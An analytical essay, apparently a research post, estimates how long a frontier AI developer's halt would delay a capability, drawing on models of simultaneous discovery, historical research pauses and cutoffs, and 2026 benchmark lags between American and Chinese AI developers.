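Real teams are not equally good. Suppose that the five teams have the same combined hazard rate as before, 2.5 a year, but the leader has a rate of 1.5 and each of the others has 0.25. The first success still comes after 4.8 months on average. If the leader drops out, the average delay is 7.2 months, six times the delay from losing one of five equal teams. If one of the small teams drops out, the delay is about two weeks. The number of companies in a race is therefore a poor guide to the delay unless we also know how strong each one is.

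Oddly, a constant hazard rate also implies that a team that has worked for three years is no closer to success than one that started this morning. That might be roughly right for a problem that needs a single insight, but building an AI model takes many steps, and a developer usually knows how many it has completed.

Suppose instead that the capability has two stages, and that each takes a team a year on average. If five equal teams start together, the average gap between the first and second to finish is still about six months. If the same two years of work are split into ten equal stages, the gap shrinks to about four months, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over many stages. So the gap can also be short without many inventors.

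Stages matter more once one team has pulled ahead. Suppose the leader has finished the first of the two stages when it halts, and the other four teams have not. The first success is then 9.7 months away on average, compared with about 6 months if the leader had continued. This delay of 3.6 months is three times the 1.2-month delay from halting a random team in the original race, although the leader would have won only about half the time.

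This seems closer to the situation in which a developer would halt. A developer that gives up a capability because it looks dangerous has probably seen early signs of it in its own models, so that developer was more likely than average to get there first. The random-team figure is therefore too low, and the would-be winner's figure is too high unless the developer was certain to win.

### Problems that get easier

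Lipton was puzzled that a problem could stay open for decades and then be solved by two people at almost the same time. He and Regan looked at five famous results and found that the problems took an average of about 27 years to solve after they were clearly stated. Rounding this to 25, and allowing a year for news to spread, they estimated that about one important theorem in 25 should be proved independently by two people. Lipton thought the true share was higher in the fields he knew best.

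Several readers told him that the model's mistake was the assumption that a theorem never gets easier to prove. In reality, other people's results keep supplying new tools. The mathematician Tim Gowers gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which one person eventually proved, but which Richard Hamilton's earlier work had turned into a very different problem. Whitty calls such an advance an "unlocking idea". In 2005, three mathematicians broke a stalemate of almost twenty years over how close together prime numbers can be, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard independently built on their breakthrough.

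If the unlocking idea comes from outside the competing teams, a halt delays the result much less than the age of the problem suggests. Suppose that five teams are stuck until such an idea appears, and that each then needs six months on average. The first success comes an average of 1.2 months after the idea, and removing the team that would have won delays it by only another 1.5 months, even if the problem has been open for fifty years. A published method or a cheaper generation of chips might unlock an AI capability in this way, and these arrive whether or not one developer has stopped.

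Sometimes the hard part is knowing what to look for. At separate lunches, the psychologist Herbert Simon told eight colleagues that he had data that followed one kind of curve for small values and another for large ones, and asked each for a smooth formula that would fit both. According to *Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004), five of the eight found one within minutes. Without knowing it, they had found the formula for radiation from hot bodies that had won Max Planck a Nobel Prize. Simon thought this showed that discovery follows ordinary logic. But he had already done much of the work by telling them that a formula existed and how it should behave at both ends. A developer that halts before it has shown others where to look may delay a capability by far more than one that halts at the last step.

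Progress can also reduce the number of people able to compete. Whitty suggests that "big machinery", meaning theories so large that few people have mastered them, makes simultaneous discovery less likely. In 1977, two groups independently made the same conjecture about colouring the lines of a network. The proof came only in 1998, in a doctoral thesis by Tom Fowler, whose supervisor was a leading expert on the theory it needed. Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof that year was very remote. Only a few of the many people who could have posed the problem could have solved it. Frontier AI is similar because few developers have the data centres it requires.

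### What an extra team adds

Merton thought there must be a number of scientists beyond which one more would barely improve the odds of solving a problem, though he did not know how to calculate it. The race model gives a rough idea. If each team has a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 39% with one team, 63% with two, 92% with five and more than 99% with ten. The tenth team raises the chance by less than one percentage point.

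Even this overstates how much extra teams help, because it treats their efforts as independent. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) distinguishes making goods from making discoveries. Twice as many factories can make twice as many robots, but two research teams may duplicate each other's work, and a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Teams that read the same papers may try the same things in the same order and get stuck at the same point.

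One way to allow for this is to let the combined speed of *n* teams grow as n^β, where β is 1 if their work never overlaps and 0 if it overlaps completely. Losing one of five teams then lengthens the wait by 25% if β is 1, but by about 12% if β is 0.5. For a wait of 4.8 months, that is a delay of five weeks or two and a half. Nobody has a good estimate of β for rival AI developers. Trammell, who was writing about huge numbers of AI researchers inside one project, says the limits on parallel work have barely been studied. He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

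The overlap could get worse as AI systems do more of the research. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and that copies of today's models share biases much more than people do. If rival companies' models also have similar biases, the companies may increasingly duplicate one another's work. Losing a typical competitor would then delay progress less, though losing the one company that works differently could delay it more.

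Trammell's other limit makes a halt by the leader more effective. Some research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding researchers or chips cannot remove that wait. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. After the leader halts, a runner-up can hire people and rent computers, but it still has to do its remaining training runs and tests in order. If the leader was one month from finishing and every rival has at least four months of sequential steps left, the halt delays the invention by at least three months, however much the rivals spend.

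## What happened when research outside AI was stopped or cut off?

War and censorship have occasionally kept scientists from hearing that a rival had beaten them. When two groups cannot read each other's work, neither stops because the other got there first, so we can see whether they find the same things. In other cases, a government or the scientists themselves held research back.

### Scientists who lost contact

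When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost most of their contact with scientists in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, the Allies boycotted their former enemies' scientists, and the boycott officially ended only in 1926. Both sides continued their research throughout.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how much the First World War delayed their arrival. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists' citations to recent work from the other side fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from their own country. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, so most scientists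 had probably not seen the new work, rather than ignoring it out of spite.

The two sides' research topics drifted apart during the war, which would be surprising if discoveries were inevitable in the strong sense. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers and found that those from opposite sides became less alike, while those from allied countries did not diverge significantly. Clancy points out that the drift continued each year until the war ended, and that the two sides did not fully converge afterwards. This suggests that scientists often work on the same problem because they have read the same recent papers. Fewer of them might have made the same discoveries if they had been working alone.

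The loss of contact also reduced output. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on leading research from the other side, while American biologists relied on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. If discoveries fell in the same proportion, ten years of progress would have taken about fourteen. This estimate is crude because counting papers doesn't measure discoveries directly. But Iaria and colleagues found fewer papers that earned Nobel Prize nominations or introduced terms that later appeared in patents.

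A developer that halts also stops supplying its rivals with new frontier work, so the biochemists' loss is a rough guide to how much those rivals might slow down. The biochemists lost much less than the 81% attributed to spillover in Gan's illustration, although they did eventually receive the German journals.

Soviet mathematicians were separated from their Western colleagues for much longer, from 1922 to 1992, though the controls varied in strictness. In 1936 the authorities attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. Officials also opened their foreign letters.

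Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared the fields that Soviet and American mathematicians were working in by the late 1980s. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but for every American paper, the Soviets published 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute much of the difference to chance. Andrey Kolmogorov happened to be in Moscow, where he founded a school that attracted brilliant students for decades, and Americans did surprisingly little work in some of its subjects. In the 1950s, John Milnor and Raoul Bott started a line of American research on manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension) that the Soviets never replicated.

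When the Soviet borders opened, some Americans found answers they had wanted for years. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, and then learned from a Soviet visitor that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

Losing one group can probably delay some discoveries by decades, but differences between fields are weak evidence for this. Mathematicians have an endless supply of problems to choose from, and their choice was not always free. The Soviet government gave little money to fields that needed equipment, and one American mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous there. When a subject was obviously important, both countries tended to work on it. Quantum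 theory, for example, was the third most popular field in each.

Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas does not seem to have transformed American mathematics, perhaps because the most important ones had already reached the United States or Americans had found them independently. He suggests taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that had stayed inside the country and checking how many had an American equivalent. That would come much closer to measuring delay than counting papers by field does.

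### One country holds back

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not new ones. The restriction lasted until March 2009. American states, companies and donors could still pay for research on new lines, and scientists in Britain, Israel, Singapore and many other countries could continue such research.

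In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tracked the papers that cited 16 founding works in the field. They compared these with papers building on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that also dates from 1998 and that the policy did not affect. Relative to other countries, American stem-cell output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

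The August decision came too late to explain the fall in 2001, because a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put a hold on grant applications. If they are right, fear of a restriction caused some of the decline in research.

The recovery came mainly from scientists who had access to private money or collaborators abroad. Those at the top 25 American universities returned almost to their expected output after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donations by 2006, but it had to keep this research physically separate from anything federally funded. Other American scientists worked with colleagues abroad, and the number of papers by these teams dipped in 2001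 but not afterwards.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) looked at the whole period to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. Americans published 34% of the world's papers on these cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The difference from the earlier result mostly reflects the longer period. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough and more than 1,800 by 2010, so a slump in the early years hardly affects the total.

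The research also moved. American states provided $250 million for it in 2007, and California came to produce 30% of the American papers. In interviews for another study, people in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance made this a good field to enter. So the restriction may have created some of the competition that made it ineffective. Tighter rules had a larger effect in the countries that imposed them. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany and Japan, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells.

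Neither group of researchers estimated how much later the world got a particular result, but their figures allow a rough upper limit on the delay. Before 2001, Americans and foreigners produced similar numbers of papers that built on the founding works. If Americans would otherwise have kept producing half, the shortfalls that Furman and colleagues found add up to about 17 months of the world's output, spread over seven years. The delay was probably much shorter than 17 months, because the field was growing quickly and others took over some of the work.

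### Everyone agrees to wait

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research almost everywhere at once. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading American biologists asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They wanted time to assess the risks. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The pause lasted about seven months for most of the experiments, and nearly two years for any that had to wait for the guidelines.

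Many laboratories could have done these experiments, so Berg would have delayed them very little by stopping alone. Because the others stopped too, the delay was probably close to the length of the pause. It may have been somewhat shorter, since scientists could plan and prepare while they waited. We cannot check this the way Furman and colleagues checked the stem-cell policy, because no country carried on as normal to serve as a comparison.

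The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan independently reached similar results on how the virus could start spreading between mammals. After an outcry over the danger, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work in January 2012. They extended the halt, and it lasted a year. Researchers funded by the US government waited slightly longer for new rules.

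This pause delayed the follow-up research but could not delay the results that had caused the alarm, because two teams already had them. Both published during the pause. If one team had quietly stopped a year earlier, the other would still have reached its result at about the same time. Delaying the results would have required both teams to stop before anyone knew what they would find.

Both pauses were voluntary. RAND makes the importance of norms one of the main themes of its report on what nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering can teach us about governing AI. Norms were easier to uphold in these two cases than they would be among AI companies, because the biologists depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion, and a few months' delay cost them little money.

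### The atomic bomb

The first five countries to test an atomic bomb did so over a period of 19 years.

| Country | First atomic test | Years after the US | First fusion bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 1953 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | 1957 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | 1968 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | 1967 |

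The years for the fusion bomb, a far more powerful weapon, come from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Ord notes that the 1953 Soviet test got most of its power from fission, the process used in the earlier bombs, and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955.

The four years in the table are how far the Soviets lagged behind the Americans, not how much later the world would have had the bomb if the Americans had stopped. The Soviets had a great deal of American and British help, without either government's consent. In September 1941 a spy gave them a summary of the secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. In 1943 they learned from spies that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and by October 1945 they had a very detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Ord reports that historians often estimate this spying saved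 the Soviets one to two years.

The Soviets also learned from Hiroshima that the bomb worked. Before anyone had built one, a government could spend a fortune and get nothing, either because a bomb was impossible or because it had stopped spending too soon. Hiroshima removed that risk, and the Soviet leadership immediately expanded its programme. The Soviets did not need spies to learn this, and secrecy could not have hidden it once the Americans had used the weapon.

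The wartime programmes give some idea of how the Soviets would have done alone, because secrecy kept most of those programmes apart. Some ideas were easy to come up with. Once news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. American, German and British scientists all thought of the plutonium bomb between May 1940 and early 1941.

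Other ideas took much longer. The Soviets had not thought of using plutonium before their spies told them about it. They had also missed an efficient reactor layout that Leo Szilard worked out in America in 1939, and found it only after espionage revealed their mistake. The Germans first tried that layout in February 1945, more than five years after Szilard. Within a single project, the gap between independent discoverers ranged from days to years, and a country needed all the essential ideas before it could build anything.

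By September 1942, the Americans had spent only about $15 million on the bomb, and they spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943. If the Americans had halted in 1942 and the Soviets had somehow kept to their actual schedule, the first bomb would have arrived in 1949. Without the time saved by espionage, it would have arrived in 1950 or 1951. Without Hiroshima, it could easily have been later, because Stalin would have had much less reason to pay for a huge programme in a country ruined by war.

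Britain could hardly have afforded to build an atomic bomb alone during the war. Its scientists were ahead of the Americans on theory in 1941, and if they had not joined the American project, they might have continued at home and built the bomb first. But they thought a plant able to produce ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. The British test of 1952 is a poor guide to what Britain could have done alone, because its scientists had worked with the Americans for years before the US Congress cut off most of the cooperation in 1946.

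A halt in 1942 would probably have bought at least four years, and five to ten seems a reasonable guess. A halt in the summer of 1945 would have bought less, because by then the Soviets had learned many of the main ideas from their spies, though they would still have lacked proof that the bomb worked. These estimates leave out know-how that the spies could not pass on in documents.

In 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, although it was not obviously behind. That April its scientists had shown that an experimental reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. The decision had no visible effect on when the world got the bomb, because the Americans were about to increase their spending enormously. They did not know that Germany had given up, and many of their scientists had joined the project to beat it. Einstein,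 who had signed the letter that first drew President Roosevelt's attention to the bomb, said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew. He adds that signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme. A halt that the other side cannot see may therefore waste an opportunity, because it gives them no reason to slow down.

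### Which halts bought time?

The time a halt buys depends less on how many rivals could do the work than on how many would continue it on a large enough scale. All five major powers in the Second World War had an atomic programme, but only the Americans had committed enough money and people to finish a bomb by 1945. An American halt could therefore have delayed the bomb by years, while the German decision did not delay it. The pause in recombinant DNA research worked because hardly any laboratories continued, although many could have.

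Stopping one group also does little if its members can take the work elsewhere. An American stem-cell researcher could find a donor to fund the work, move to California or write a paper with someone in Israel. The Manhattan Project's work could not be moved in these ways, because the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and spent about 60% of its budget at a single site, Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Its scientists could have emigrated, but no other country had comparable plants for them to work in.

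People need time to find a way around a restriction, so its effect can be largest at the start. American stem-cell research was furthest behind in 2002 and 2003, before the donations had arrived and the separate laboratories were ready. A two-year restriction might therefore have slowed American scientists more per month than an eight-year one. This is encouraging for advocates of a short halt, but a rival that already has money, staff and laboratories would not need two years to adjust.

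A field-wide agreement avoids this problem as long as nobody leaves it. Such an agreement is probably easiest to reach when the work is far from a valuable product, as in 1974, and participants expect the pause to be short. Frontier AI companies already have paying customers and investors, who could take their money to whichever company continued. They are closer to the stem-cell researchers in that respect, but closer to the Manhattan Project in needing enormous and expensive facilities.

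## How far behind the leader are rival AI developers?

AI developers release their models, so outsiders can test them and date each developer's progress far more precisely than anyone could during the race for the atomic bomb. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest-scoring public models and were between a week and four months apart. The best Chinese models were usually four to nine months behind, depending partly on how we convert test scores into time lags.

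### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Benchmarks go out of date once models can solve nearly all of the tasks, and two models have often taken different ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Roughly, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

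score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. One way to turn a score difference into months is therefore to divide it by 14 and multiply by 12. Another is to count the months between the release of the first model that reached the follower's score and the follower's own release.

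For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, the two methods happen to give the same lag of 4.4 months. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when the best public model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5, and scores on trend take 4.4 months to rise by those 5.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release.

Estimates of the lag often disagree. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average score difference in early 2026 at 8 points. If scores rise by 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, rather than the four in the title. Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

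The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if we treat the American scores as exact, Kimi K3's lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

### The leading American companies

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, it scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate, a five-point gain takes 4.3 months, so we might have expected OpenAI to need about four months to catch up. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

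The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how long the frontier has usually taken to rise five points, not how long a particular rival needs. OpenAI wasn't starting from 169 on 9 November, because it already had a stronger model nearly ready. Individual models also score well above or below the trend. Epoch's trend line for mid-November was at 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range.

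OpenAI could hardly have studied Fable 5.2 and copied it in eight days. The interval is therefore more like the gap between two independent inventors than the time a follower needs to catch up, although both companies had years of each other's earlier work to learn from. If Anthropic had stopped just before finishing Fable 5.2, the public would probably have got a model of that strength about a week later than it did.

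Anthropic used to be further behind. In Epoch's data, Anthropic took seven months to pass OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), four to pass GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), three to pass GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) and about seven weeks to pass GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). Google has also led briefly. Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days in spring 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days that autumn.

Other developers were further behind by mid-August 2026. The table uses Epoch's scores and counts the months since any model first scored as high.

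| Developer | Its best public model | Score | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 | – | Leader |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 | – | Leader until 9 June |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 5.3 |
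| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 4.9 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.9 |

At that point, two American companies held what people usually call America's lead over China. Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the frontier than the best Chinese developers. I would not read much into the order of the followers, since they are within about two points of one another and Google's entry comes from its line of smaller, cheaper models.

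### Chinese developers

Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, and seven on average. Epoch's newer scores show a similar lag for 2026. Chinese developers matched GPT-5 after eight months, Gemini 3 Pro after six and GPT-5.2 Pro after seven.

These lags are longer than those in the table because they start from the leader's model and count the months until a follower reaches it. The table starts from the follower's newest model, so it measures the gap just after a release, when the follower is closest to the leader. The longer count is usually more relevant to a halt, because we want to know how long others would take to reach what the leader was about to build.

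In a more recent comparison, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) said that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162, and that the first model to exceed this was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April, six months earlier. Epoch's September data put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, so the six-month lag holds only if Kimi's score was rounded up from below 161.7. Otherwise, the first model to exceed it was Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and the lag is four and a half months.

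Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro had a score of 159.4 in its May data, and the later increase equals two months of progress at the trend rate. Six months is a reasonable estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, but it could easily be wrong by two months in either direction. Three weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, the new American models were 12 points ahead of it, or about ten months of progress at the trend rate.

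Abu Baker argued that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead to China, citing a study of that lead by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The measured lags support this, at least for public models. Abu Baker also pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had placed the best Chinese developer about six months behind in mid-2026, which was close to what happened.

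Other estimates are similar. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November. The two estimates may not be independent, because both men could have relied on the same public tests.

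The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores show a similar lag, since GPT-5 had passed DeepSeek's score eight and a half months earlier. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of only three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief.

### Openly released models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models largely overlaps with China's lag behind America. Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months for early 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch found in October 2025.

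Britain's AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous ability, attacking computer systems. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

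The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model might get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also thinks its tests slightly understated what the open models could do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

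AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. By autumn, one had reached a similar level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its weights in November, a lag of five months.

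### Have the lags become shorter?

Rivals' lags behind the leader have become much shorter since the early 2020s. Epoch's list starts in 2023, so the GPT-3 rows below rely on the developers' own comparisons.

| Leader's model | Model that matched it | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2021 | 18 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B (open-weight), May 2022 | 23 |
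| GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 12 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (open-weight), July 2024 | 16 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (first Chinese match), September 2024 | 18 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (first Chinese match), April 2026 | 8 |

A Chinese developer took 18 months to match GPT-4, which is longer than Epoch's stated maximum of 14. The difference probably comes from DeepSeek-V2, which appeared 14 months after GPT-4 and falls just short of it in the newer scores.

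The lags have shown no clear trend since 2025. The lag between OpenAI and Anthropic has shrunk, open models' lag in cyberattacks shrank and then held steady, and Epoch's measure of open models' overall lag grew by a month.

The best models also improve more in a month than they used to. Epoch estimates that they gained only 6 points a year before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived. An 18-month lag at that pace equals 9 points, slightly less than an eight-month lag at the newer pace of 14 points a year. Chinese developers may therefore have halved their lag in time without getting any closer in ability.

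### What the measurements miss

Public tests cover only publicly released models, and the leaders have stronger ones. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back. Epoch's list has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April. If a leader withholds its best model, the measured lag is too short. The security researcher Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief that Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the measured lag could instead be too long.

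Release dates can be misleading even for models that do come out. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the release shortens every rival's apparent lag by four months. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. DeepMind had therefore matched GPT-3 after about seven months, although the announcements were 18 months apart.

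A release date also doesn't always show how little a developer had to build from scratch. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the October model uses the same base as July's Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. That training raised its score by almost five points in about three months, somewhat faster than the frontier's usual pace.

Developers can choose which test results to publish, and can train for tests they expect others to run. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It was almost four points behind on Epoch's index. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 also beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces.

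The same model did far worse at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, might explain its uneven abilities.

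Someone deciding whether to halt work on a single capability should therefore look at the lag in that capability, not the overall score. Even that lag can overstate how far behind a follower is if the follower has deliberately limited its model. Moonshot said it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, so the company may have been able to build a more capable model than the tests show.

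Some comparisons can't be converted into time, and a small percentage gap on a rating scale does not mean that the follower is about to catch up. Futurism quotes a Stanford report that put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, based on ratings from the testing site Arena. On Epoch's index, the gap at the end of that month was about nine points, or eight months of progress at the trend rate.

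### How long would a follower need alone?

All these lags come from a period when the leaders kept releasing new models, so followers benefited from spillover that would run out after a halt.

Gan's model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a follower has been keeping pace at a lag of *L* months, and that spillover supplies a share *s* of its progress. If the leader halts, the time the follower needs to reach the same point is

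T = L × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s

If the leader halts with a six-month lead, the follower would take about seven months to catch up if spillover supplies 30% of its progress, roughly the share of output that American biochemists lost in the First World War. It would take a little over eight months if the share is 50%, and about twelve if it is 81%, as in Gan's illustration. Nobody has measured the share for AI, so the catch-up time is uncertain even when the lag is known.

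Anthropic has argued that China stays close by evading export controls on chips and distilling American models, and that stopping both might give the US and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a policy, and its figure is a forecast of the combined effect of losing chips and spillover. Still, at least one leading developer seems to think its followers would be much slower on their own.

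The formula also assumes that the follower keeps pursuing the same goal. A company knows the work is worth paying for once it has watched a rival's product succeed, but if it sees the leader stop, it might conclude that the goal was too dangerous, too expensive or impossible. This correction matters much less for OpenAI and Anthropic, because each already has the staff and computers to work at the frontier, and a one-week lag would still be short if it doubled.

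## Does catching up wait for ideas?

When a Chinese developer takes eight months to match an American model, it may spend some of that time working out what the Americans did. How long that takes depends on what it already knows. It may have an idea, which can fit in a sentence, but lack good evidence that the idea produces a large gain in a large model. Or it may know that something works but lack the recipe, which includes which problems to train on, how to reward the answers and what to do when training goes wrong.

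### From o1 to R1 in four months

Reasoning models are a good test because we can date most of the steps in their development. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the gain came from reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning. Two graphs showed the score rising steadily with longer training and with more time to think. OpenAI also published a few complete examples of the reasoning, in which the model noticed mistakes and tried again. It kept the algorithm and the training data secret and hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its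 competitive advantage.

| Date | Developer and model | What the developer disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | Scores, the general approach, a few examples |
| 16 November 2024 | Moonshot, k0-math | Scores |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | Scores and visible reasoning |
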